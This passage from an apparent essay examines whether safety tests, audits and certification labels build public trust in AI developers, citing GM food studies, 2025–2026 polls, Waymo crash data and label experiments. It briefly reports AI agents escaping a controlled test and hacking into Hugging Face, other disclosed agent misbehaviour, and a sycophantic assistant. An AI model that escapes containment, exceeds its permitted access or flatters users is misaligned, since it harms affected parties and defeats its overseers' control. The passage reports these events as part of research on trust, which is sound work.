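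A Swedish experiment from 2018 supports the same conclusion. Sleboda and Lagerkvist asked people how they saw the risks and benefits of gene technology, then tailored messages about a GM potato to their answers. People who saw high risks read that the potato was less risky than they thought, and people who saw low risks read about its benefits. Some messages gave reasons for their claims, and others only stated them. Attitudes and product preferences improved in two of the four groups, including one that started out negative and considered GM food very risky. Only 1,554 of the 3,243 participants completed both stages, and those who stayed may have been more interested in the subject. Even so, a message that addressed what worried people seems to have improved their attitudes, which the general brochure of 1999 did not do.

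The source of the information explains the results less well than it first appears to. The balanced brochure failed whether it carried the name of industry, consumers or the European Commission, and Diamond, Bernauer and Mayer found that trust in the source rarely mattered. Information from scientists and teachers seemed to work better than information from people with something to sell, but the experiments that worked also differed in length, content and country. In one, for example, people studied genetics for five weeks rather than reading a leaflet. None of these experiments let people question the experts or argue back, as participants could in the British public debate on GM crops.

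These results are also hard to apply to AI companies because most of the studies did not measure trust in producers. The meta-analysis of consensus messages measured beliefs, the teaching experiment measured attitudes, perceived risk and willingness to eat GM food, and the Vermont study measured opposition and concern. Participants in the four-country experiments were asked whether an industry body was honest, but the body was fictitious and the question came only after the message. These experiments therefore cannot show whether a good safety result makes people trust the company that announces it. Trust might still follow later. If people's view of a company partly reflects their view of its technology, a student who has come to accept GM food may also come to think better of the firms that sell it.

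## Polls on AI companies, and public opinion of driverless cars

Most of the GM food experiments did not measure trust in producers, but pollsters have asked directly about trust in AI companies and found little. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, ran the largest of these polls, the first Anthropic Public Record, with the polling firm YouGov between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Of the 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over who were polled, 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI (Anthropic, 2026). AI companies came last among the institutions listed, just below state and local government (19 per cent), the federal government (20 per cent) and international bodies (20 per cent), while 43 per cent trusted independent experts.

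Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry. But its question was about authority. Someone may believe every figure in a company's system card and still not want that company to decide how society uses AI.

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in businesses generally, so a respondent might have been thinking of a bank that uses a chatbot rather than the chatbot's developer. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), from a progressive polling group, includes a survey of "battleground" congressional districts, where elections tend to be close.

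| Poll | When and whom | What people rated | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov.–Dec. 2025, Americans aged 16 and over | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about AI | 15% |
| Navigator Research | July 2026, battleground districts only | AI companies, favourably or unfavourably | 23% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released Sept. 30, 2026, US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies ("a lot" or "some") | 24% |
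| Gallup | 2026, US adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly ("a lot" or "some") | 27% |

The results are fairly similar, considering how much the questions differ. The wording matters more when pollsters name individuals. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 69 per cent said they didn't trust Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best of the nine executives, and only 35 per cent trusted him. But in a national survey reported in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 65 per cent of Americans were unfamiliar with Altman, and 83 per cent with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Young adults may know these names better than most, but some who said they didn't trust an executive probably meant that they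 had no reason to trust a stranger, which is milder than believing he would act badly. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from November 13, avoids names by asking about "major AI companies". It also asks whether the leaders deserve trust, and a respondent could say they do without being willing to depend on them.

The polls suggest that people think fairly highly of AI products but less of the companies' motives. In Anthropic's survey, 75 per cent thought that AI was at least as good as humans at research, and 44 per cent thought so for service and support, the task with the lowest rating. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Americans thought the industry had designed its own proposals for regulation mainly to benefit the companies, while 9 per cent thought it had designed them mainly to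 protect the public. The theory of value similarity would predict this, but the public may also doubt the companies' skill at making chatbots safe, which is different from skill at making them useful.

People also seem to judge AI companies more harshly than AI itself. In Navigator's battleground survey, 65 per cent viewed AI companies unfavourably, whereas in its national survey in October 2026, 45 per cent viewed AI unfavourably. The surveys covered different populations three months apart, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, it is hard to explain distrust of developers as merely a by-product of disliking the technology. Poortinga and Pidgeon interpreted trust in the regulators of GM food in that way, as a by-product of people's attitudes to GM food.

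### Other countries

AI companies are unpopular in Britain as well. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons say they are not fans of the AI giants. However, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that Britons think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms.

Americans may be unusually gloomy about AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that they are more pessimistic about its effects on jobs and online disinformation than people in most of the 32 countries it surveyed. The Swedish article *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron* ("AI was going to win the world, instead distrust is growing"; Staunstrup, 2026) describes trust in AI as still high in China and parts of Asia and Latin America. The same developers sell their models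 in many countries with the same system cards, although the leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in China. Differences in trust between countries must therefore come largely from something other than safety evidence, such as people's trust in their government or their hopes for economic growth. Most of the detailed polling is American, so its results may not hold elsewhere.

### Support for outside testing

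Americans who distrust AI companies still want safety evidence from them. In Verasight's survey of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, 89 per cent supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share supported requiring an independent review before release. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed this.

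Americans also clearly prefer independent safety testing. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 72 per cent said independent experts should run safety tests before release, while 48 per cent named the government and 37 per cent the companies themselves. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, so some who named the companies may also have wanted someone else to run tests. Developers currently run most of the tests, although that option had the least support.

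Some of this agreement comes from the format of the questions. Verasight offered four answers on independent review, from strong support to strong opposition, with no option for people who were undecided. In the same survey, it asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe, and this time it let them say that they did not know enough about the situation. Fifty-six per cent chose that answer, 30 per cent chose the government and 14 per cent chose Anthropic. Many people who favour independent review have probably given little thought to who the reviewers would be.

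Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found similar uncertainty when they surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more, and 48 per cent gave it a 10. The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The choices were private firms, the US government, a foreign government, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

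"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. Sargent and colleagues plausibly interpret it as having no opinion, but it could also mean that the respondent trusted none of the candidates. Among the arrangements offered, people preferred the two kinds of partnership. The support for international bodies is surprising, because the same respondents thought it very important that the United States lead the world in AI. But the question was about who should run advanced AI, and someone might want a partnership to run the systems without wanting it to test them.

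#### Would a pass create trust?

People may strongly support tests and still not trust a developer that passes them, because they often want tests when they distrust someone. A diner may support restaurant inspections because they get dirty kitchens closed, and think no better of the owners whose kitchens pass. There is a hint of this in the RAND survey, where the more importance people gave to monitoring, the less likely they were to choose private firms over "none of the above". In Verasight's survey, 80 per cent of respondents wanted the federal government to be able to block a system that it found to pose a risk. People who want the government to have that power are relying on its control over the company, which on Annette Baier's view isn't trust in the company. In the experiment by Miles and colleagues, people also welcomed a system for tracing GM ingredients without gaining trust in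 regulators.

Still, the polls give some reason for optimism about independent tests. In Anthropic's survey, nearly three times as many people trusted independent experts as trusted AI companies, so people should find a favourable result more believable if it comes from the experts. They might then believe that a model is safe without thinking any better of its maker. Settling this would take an experiment rather than a poll about policy.

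### Opinion after the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that neither company knew about it at first. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that summer and later published other cases of its agents misbehaving, 19 in all by mid-October, according to Fortune. Developers had published test results for years, but the public was now also hearing about failures that happened outside tests.

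Under the asymmetry principle, these incidents should have damaged trust badly, but opinion was already poor before they happened. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* found that in February more Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years than a positive one. Support for outside review was also already so high in Verasight's June survey that it had little room to grow.

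Quinnipiac provides one of the best comparisons because it asked the same question in March and September. In September, 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. An incident involving hackers and a company most people have never heard of may not affect what they expect from AI in their own lives, even if it changes what they think of OpenAI.

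Other polls became more negative, but the changes are hard to connect to the incidents. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange describes, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. The difference between two polls of that size has a margin of about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Both polls also came after the July break-in, so neither measures opinion before it.

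Gallup found a larger change over a year. The share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, though it had been 40 per cent in 2023. From 2025 to 2026, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent, and among adults under 30 it fell from 30 to 20 per cent. With one measurement a year, nobody can tell how much of these changes came from news about agents and how much from, say, worry about jobs.

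#### Navigator's October result

Navigator's surveys, by contrast, found that opinion of AI improved. In September 2026, 42 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably. On October 1–5, after a month of warnings about AI, the figures were 46 and 45 per cent. This suggests that incidents and alarming disclosures do not always reduce the public's goodwill.

Politics may explain most of this change. Among Republicans, favourable views rose from 47 to 54 per cent and unfavourable views fell from 48 to 39 per cent. Among men aged 55 and over, favourable views rose even more, from 41 to 52 per cent. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had held a summit with technology companies and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, so some of his supporters may have followed his lead. However, 59 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about these events,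 so the summit alone is less likely to have changed so many minds.

September may have been the unusual month. The October figures for Republicans and older men were close to those of December 2025, which suggests that a burst of bad news temporarily lowered favourability. Chance may also have played a part, especially in the smaller samples of single groups. Eiser and his colleagues found only a modest rise in opposition to nuclear power after Chernobyl, so opinion of AI could also be fairly resilient.

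Favourability towards AI rose, but trust in its developers may have changed differently. In the same October survey, Altman and Amodei each had more critics than admirers among the minority who knew of them. A person can come to like a chatbot more while thinking less of the company behind it because the company lost control of its agents.

#### Bad news and the admission of it

September's news makes it even harder to identify the effect of the incidents. An Anthropic researcher publicly resigned out of fear that AI might wipe out humanity, and leaders of several developers called for AI development to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed the news about these calls, and 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll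 of 2,140 adults on September 24–28 in which 64 per cent held that view. People could have formed these views because of the incidents, the resignation, or the leaders' calls.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to compare two dangers, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents. In late 2025, Anthropic had also found more worry about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". The questions differed, but the order of people's concerns seems to have stayed the same through the summer, despite the incidents.

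None of this shows how OpenAI's disclosures affected its reputation, because people learned of the failures and the company's candour at the same time. A better test would be to describe the same incident to everyone, but tell some people that OpenAI had revealed it and others that a journalist had. If candour increases trust, the second group should trust OpenAI less.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a better test of whether a safety record can build trust, because their makers can cite results from public roads. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, in an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

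Crash data on driverless cars are much easier to understand than a system card. Most people know what a crash is, and many drive, so they have some idea of how safely people drive. It's also harder for a company to arrange a good result on the road than in its own laboratory, because other drivers, the police and insurers all see crashes. A 2024 study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a large reinsurance company, examined insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than would be expected from human drivers.

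Waymo carried out the 270-million-mile analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Deaths are too rare for a precise comparison. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, which at the same rate would mean only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has analysed. But the difference in injuries is so large that modest changes in the comparison would not remove it.

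Public trust in driverless cars had not risen much by early 2025, despite a good safety record. In annual surveys by the American motoring organisation AAA, the share of drivers who said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle rose from 55 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2023. It had fallen only to 61 per cent by early 2025, when 13 per cent said they would trust such a vehicle. Waymo had driven tens of millions of miles without a human driver by then. Its largest body of evidence came later, so these surveys do not measure how people responded to the latest figures.

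In 2026, Gallup asked Americans to compare AI with people at several tasks. The share who think AI drives worse than people had fallen by seven percentage points since 2023, a larger drop than for any other task. Most of the shift was to the view that AI drives about as well as people. The share who think it drives better barely changed, though Waymo's figures imply that its own cars drive better than people.

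Waymo's safety record may not explain the seven-point change. Over the same period, the share who thought AI was worse than people at giving financial advice fell by six points, and for medical advice it fell by five, though AI advisers have no published record comparable to Waymo's. People may just have come to think that AI in general is more capable, and applied that opinion to cars.

One possible reason the record has not had more effect is that many people have probably never seen the figures. They may also judge all self-driving cars together, including those of less careful companies. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and such an accident is easier to remember than a percentage. The research on perceived risk suggests another reason, which is that passengers in a driverless car give up control even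 if they are less likely to be injured.

### Riders, users and self-selection

J.D. Power, a market research company, has found that people who have ridden in driverless taxis have much more confidence in self-driving technology than consumers in general. Riding may build trust, but this effect is hard to separate from self-selection. People who are terrified of driverless cars will not order one, and those frightened by their first ride may not order another. A company that surveys its regular customers will therefore find few frightened people, even if riding does not reassure anyone.

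Even if riding builds trust, riders may not be responding to the safety record. Injury crashes are so rare that a person could ride every day for years without noticing any difference in crash rate between Waymo and an average human driver. Passengers do notice whether the car brakes smoothly and waits for pedestrians, which gives them confidence in the next ride but little evidence about whether Waymo would hide a defect.

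Polls show a similar pattern among chatbot users. In the Gallup survey described by Vigers and Lall, 46 per cent of AI users trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31 per cent of all adults. Anthropic found that the roughly 6 per cent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives trusted AI companies more than the general public did, and were less inclined to want AI development slowed or stopped.

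But these heavy users also trusted every other institution in the survey more, including the federal government, and using a chatbot is unlikely to make anyone trust the government more. A simpler explanation is that trusting people are quicker to take up AI. Nearly two thirds of the heavy users called themselves early adopters of technology, compared with 30 per cent of the public, and they were more often young, male, urban and college-educated. Anthropic itself thinks these differences in outlook probably explain why heavy users worry less about AI's harms.

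Changes over time also count against the idea that use creates trust. In Navigator's surveys, the share of Americans who used AI at least weekly rose from 49 per cent in December 2025 to 56 per cent the following October. Gallup found that the share who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent in 2026, and that it also rose among the youngest adults. Yet over the same period, the share of adults under 30 who thought that AI does more harm than good rose from 27 to 47 per cent. If familiarity built trust by itself, young people should have become more positive. Perhaps experience did make them more positive, but worry about jobs outweighed it. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in one year.

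To find out whether use improves attitudes, researchers could offer free rides or a chatbot subscription to randomly chosen people and compare their attitudes with those of people who received nothing. Attitudes improved after the GM cheese tasting, so use plausibly causes some of the gap between users and non-users, but neither J.D. Power's surveys nor the AI polls can show how much.

### Strength of feeling and behaviour

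The polls are a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Respondents give up nothing by supporting independent testing, and most people will support most sensible-sounding safeguards if asked about them one at a time. Anthropic instead asked people to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. Legal liability for AI companies was included by 47 per cent, putting safety before growth by 44 per cent, and independent watchdogs with real power by only 29 per cent. Outside oversight is popular, but many people would rather be able to make a company pay for the damage it does.

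Answers about fear are similarly hard to interpret. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems might threaten human survival, but about half of them were only "somewhat concerned", an answer people may choose without having thought much about the subject. For all but three of the 20 harms listed in the Anthropic survey, a majority said they were "not worried". People may sound more frightened when asked a single question about an enormous danger than when rating a long list of dangers.

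People's opinions of AI are also a poor guide to whether they use it. In Navigator's December 2025 survey, 70 per cent of Americans were concerned about the growing use of AI, but 77 per cent used it themselves. In October 2026, 35 per cent of those with an unfavourable view of AI reported using it. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and tests but is deeply concerned about its effects on children. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told them that he expected self-driving trucks to threaten his job and said, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it."

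## Experiments with audit and certification labels on AI systems

Most people who want outside tests of AI will never read the results, but a certification label could show them that a product has passed. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification partly because, in a 2025 Pew survey, 59 per cent of the American public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But 55 per cent of the AI experts in that survey felt the same way, which suggests that ignorance explains little of the distrust.

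In several experiments with audit and certification labels on AI systems, some labels raised trust far more than any leaflet about GM food did, and others made no difference.

### The experiments with the largest effects

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest gains, from three experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company that used an AI system called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some also saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanation of it. In the second experiment, another group saw a more detailed label listing seven requirements proposed by a European Commission expert group.

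Everyone then rated the system on seven-point scales. Questions about MyJob's competence measured "cognitive trust". Questions about its goodwill and integrity, such as whether it "cares about my well-being", measured "affective trust". Participants also rated how willing they would be to use such a system.

| Experiment | People | Label | Gain in cognitive trust | Gain in affective trust | Gain in willingness to use |
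|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | With requirements | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | With requirements | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The label raised trust every time, but by very different amounts. The simple label's effect on cognitive trust was more than twice as large in the second experiment as in the first, although the system, label and questions were the same. The 95 per cent confidence intervals (0.52 to 1.38 in the first, 1.75 to 2.36 in the second) do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

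The way participants were recruited may have contributed to the results. The researchers found both samples through social media and direct messages, and people who answer such messages may know the researchers or guess what they hope to find. Most participants lived in Germany, their average age was about 28, and nearly half were students. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 38 people, almost a quarter of those who took part, for failing an attention check.

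The third experiment deserves the most weight because it used a paid online panel matched to the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Here the detailed label raised cognitive trust by 0.79 points instead of 2.63. That is still about two thirds of a standard deviation, roughly four times the effect that messages about scientific consensus had on people's beliefs about GM food. But even with the label, willingness to use the system averaged 4.04, almost exactly the middle of the scale.

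The gain in affective trust is harder to explain under the sceptical argument. If technical results reveal little about motives, a label should make a system seem more competent but not more well-meaning. The researchers also expected the label to affect cognitive trust more than affective trust, but found this only in the second experiment. One explanation is that the label certified ethical requirements as well as technical ones, so it carried more information about motives than a score on a virus-planning test does. It is also unclear what people mean when they agree that hiring software cares about them.

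The third experiment also compared high-stakes and low-stakes systems. Some participants rated MyJob and a system for university admissions, while others rated systems that recommended music and television series. People considered the first two systems much more consequential, but the label worked about equally well for both pairs. The researchers suggest that people treat a label as a sign that somebody has already taken the risks into account. It is uncertain whether this also applies to the risk of a catastrophe, since being turned down for a job interview is a much smaller and more familiar harm.

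#### The loss of trust in unlabelled systems

Each participant in the third experiment rated two systems. Half the participants saw one system with the label and one without it, while the other half saw two unlabelled systems. People who also saw a labelled system rated the unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 among people who saw no label. They were also less willing to use it (3.03 against 3.32). The difference in affective trust was smaller and could be due to chance.

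A labelling scheme could therefore reduce trust in developers that have not been audited, whether or not their models are safe. This would put pressure on developers that avoid scrutiny but also penalise small companies that cannot afford an audit. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even a limited audit of a leading AI system could cost $300,000 to $600,000.

The loss may be smaller outside the laboratory, because participants read an explicit statement that the unlabelled system had not received a certification label, and few companies would print that on a product. The control group read the same statement, so part of the label's apparent benefit in this experiment may be a penalty for lacking one.

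People seem to rate unlabelled products more generously when nobody points out that the label is missing. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 participants fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label indicating low to high trustworthiness. Participants rated products without a label about the same as products with a mid-level label. A label with several levels has an advantage over a simple pass mark because it shows poor grades. When a product has no pass mark, buyers cannot tell whether it failed the audit or never had one.

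### Which worries a label eases

In an earlier Swiss study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues looked more closely at what people want from a label. They interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 Swiss residents. They used an existing mark, the Digital Trust Label, whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

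In the interviews, the label eased worries about data, such as who stores it, who might misuse it and whether the company passes it on, but it did not show whether the AI system gives the right answers. One interviewee wanted a criterion showing that a system had been correct 99 per cent of the time rather than 80. Some feared that a label without such figures could encourage "blind trust". In the survey, 55 per cent agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, and 21 per cent disagreed.

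An AI developer would face a wider gap between what the label covers and what people worry about. None of the label's four categories covers whether a model could help someone make a weapon or could evade its monitors. A label on data protection might still reassure people about these dangers, because they do not always know what a label covers. Eleven of the 12 interviewees understood "security" much as the label's criteria define it, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way.

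The survey participants chose one high-stakes and one low-stakes use of AI and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, first without the label and then with it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses (medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval) and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes uses (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison). These are small to medium effects. De Almeida and colleagues later found no such difference between high and low stakes. The larger increase for high-stakes uses in the Swiss survey may be partly because trust in the low-stakes systems had less room to rise.

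The study had no control group, so some of the rise may come from asking the same question again after introducing a label, since participants could guess what answer the researchers might want. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although independent researchers designed and analysed the study.

Asked an open question about who should award a label, 49 per cent of participants named the government, 37 per cent a non-governmental organisation and 5 per cent a company. Interviewees wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they certify. A label from an unbiased third party was also the most popular option in interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025). But an auditor's independence may have little effect on people's trust even if they prefer it, just as people say they want outside testing but don't necessarily trust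 companies that pass.

### Experiments in which certification did little

Two studies whose researchers registered their plans in advance found that certification generally did not raise trust. The first, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), tested trust seals on AI systems and found that trust rose only among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This fits the calculation with Bayes' rule, in which an auditor's approval is weak evidence to a reader who suspects that the auditor is captured. An unfamiliar AI auditor may therefore have to earn trust itself before its approval can raise trust in the systems it certifies.

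In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) ran the second study with 520 people on a German online panel. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest some of it. One group got an AI adviser called FinBot with no information about its quality. A second group was told that FinBot had been certified by TÜV, a German organisation well known for inspecting cars. A third group was told that FinBot had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified for every possible input. A fourth group got a human adviser with a professional certificate.

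Neither the certificate nor the proof, which was the stronger evidence, raised average trust in FinBot. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.16 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, and these differences could easily be due to chance. With about 130 people in each group, the researchers would almost certainly have detected a gain as large as the one in the British experiment.

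The amounts people invested also did not differ significantly. The average was about €51,700 without assurance, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof. The median was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 in the other two groups, so a small effect on behaviour remains possible. The only clear effect of assurance was that people felt they understood FinBot better.

Participants then learned that their imaginary investment had either gained 10 per cent or lost 3 per cent a year over five years. This result substantially affected their trust. It was more persuasive than a mathematical proof, even though an adviser's investment results, unlike a proof, depend partly on luck.

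#### Why the results conflict

The wording may explain much of the conflict. De Almeida and colleagues told participants in their third experiment that a labelled system met the criteria "to be considered trustworthy", and then asked whether they trusted it. Tausch and colleagues told people that certification did not ensure that FinBot functioned correctly. That disclaimer would be accurate for most certificates. If it is why the TÜV certificate had no effect, an honest label will build less trust than a vague one.

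Another possibility is what researchers call a trust tipping point, where a label helps a system people distrust but adds nothing once they trust it enough. An AI system that screens job applicants may fall below that point, and a bank's investment tool above it. If so, labels could help AI companies, which start from a low level of trust. However, the British label also worked for music recommendations, which few people find suspicious.

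People may also come to rely on their experience with a system instead of its label. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification raised their trust and lowered their vigilance at first, but these effects diminished once they had used the system. This pattern could mislead chatbot users, because daily use shows them whether a chatbot writes good letters but not whether it could help someone build a weapon, which is the kind of danger an audit would look for.

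Labels that carry bad news seem to have modest effects too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI system, one that tended to flatter and agree with its users. A warning about this lowered people's trust in the system's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and in its performance by 0.11, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. The asymmetry principle implies that bad news should have a larger effect than good news, but this experiment cannot test that because it had no favourable label for comparison. It does show that people can report less trust in an AI system and still rely on it about as much.

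### Trust in the product and trust in its maker

Nearly all of these experiments measured trust in a product. Pfeuffer also asked participants about the brand, which makes this small study unusually relevant to AI developers. A better trustworthiness label increased people's trust in the product, their acceptance of it, their intention to use it and the amount of money they thought it was worth, but the label did not change their opinion of the brand.

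People accepted that the fridge was trustworthy but thought no better of the company that made it, which is what we would expect if the sceptical argument is right. They may reasonably have credited the inspectors, or concluded that any company would build a safe fridge if it had to display the inspection result.

This evidence is limited, however. The brands and fridges were fictional, so participants had little reason to hold any opinion of the brands. Pfeuffer planned to add participants until the evidence about trust, acceptance and intention to use was clear, and stopped at 100. This rule did not cover opinions of the brand, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest change in them. People also judge brands on many things besides honesty, so someone could become slightly more willing to believe a brand without liking it more.

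A well-known developer might gain more trust from a favorable audit than a lesser-known one, because the audit could disprove something people already suspect. Or it might gain less, because people have already made up their minds. The research on GM food suggests that established attitudes are harder to shift, but none of the label experiments described here used a real AI company.

### Do audits make a company's claims more credible?

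Supporters of AI audits often assume that audits build trust. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) states that passing an audit "enhances investor confidence and stakeholder trust". Brundage and colleagues argue more carefully that a company's own statements are less credible than those of people without a conflict of interest, and that audits would give investors, insurers and organisations that buy AI systems better reasons for confidence.

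Their argument concerns incentives and the experience of other industries, and its main audiences are professional. An insurer can read an audit report, question the auditor and charge more if the answers are poor, and a government department can refuse to buy. Most people will see at most a certification mark or a headline, so an audit could reassure an insurer without affecting public opinion.

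Studies from other industries do include ordinary consumers. Scharowski and colleagues cite research in which third-party certification increased trust in environmental labels. Tausch and colleagues review studies of security seals on online shops. One from 2016 found that a seal raised trust and reduced people's concerns, but one from 2008 found no effect, possibly because people did not know what the seal meant. In surveys, about 71 per cent of investors who had used automated advisers said professional designations were very important in choosing a financial adviser. The experiment with FinBot suggests that such stated preferences may not predict how people respond.

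Consumers also misread these seals. In 1999, Houston and Taylor found that a seal called WebTrust, which vouched for a shop's business practices and security, led people to expect better products. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar "expectations gap" in financial auditing. Much of the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, whereas auditors see their job as more limited. Certification can thus make a claim more credible than the evidence justifies. When such a claim proves false, other companies may suffer too. According to Brundage and colleagues, failures such as the 2008 contaminated milk scandal in China spread distrust from one company to the next, and the distrust can last for years.

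### What the experiments leave out

MyJob, FinBot and Pfeuffer's fridges were invented for the experiments, so nobody had audited them. Inventing products is a sensible way to keep participants' past experience out of the results, but the results then also show that a label can raise trust without any sound check behind it. The TÜV department named in the FinBot experiment was real, but it was not yet certifying AI systems.

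A public label might look the same whether the audit behind it was strong or weak. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and take the company's statements largely at face value. At the highest, they look for deliberate deception and monitor the company continuously. The label that listed its seven requirements raised trust more than the simple one, which shows that people respond to detail, but an auditor could have checked those requirements badly.

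Labels can also go out of date. The Digital Trust Label lasts three years, with two further audits in that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A label that expired this way might be more accurate, but nobody knows whether it would reassure people.

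Participants in these experiments also saw the label briefly and heard no criticism of it, such as a rival accusing the auditor of taking the company's money or a journalist reporting that a certified system had failed. An AI developer's label would soon face such criticism, as the nuclear industry's advertisements did in Nevada.

Experiments that could fill these gaps are relatively scarce. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys, while only 12.4 per cent used survey experiments. They conclude that trust in AI depends partly on whether people think a system fits public values and on the history of the institutions involved, which experiments with invented companies leave out by design.

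### An experiment on AI developers

A better experiment would ask participants about a real developer and measure trust in the company separately from trust in its model. It would also have to tell them the truth, since false reports about a real company's safety could do harm. A developer could make this possible by commissioning audits of the same model on different terms. If the audits reached the same favourable finding, researchers could randomly assign each participant to read about one audit or about the developer's own test.

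| Group | Who tested the model | Who paid | Who decided whether to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No safety information | – | – |
| 2 | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| 3 | An outside auditor | The developer | The developer |
| 4 | An outside auditor | The developer | The auditor |
| 5 | An outside auditor | A public fund | The auditor |

Group 4 resembles the arrangement in New Mexico, where the Department of Energy paid for the independent monitor but could not stop it from publishing. Comparing group 4 with group 3 would show how much the freedom to publish matters, and comparing it with group 5 would show how much the funding source matters.

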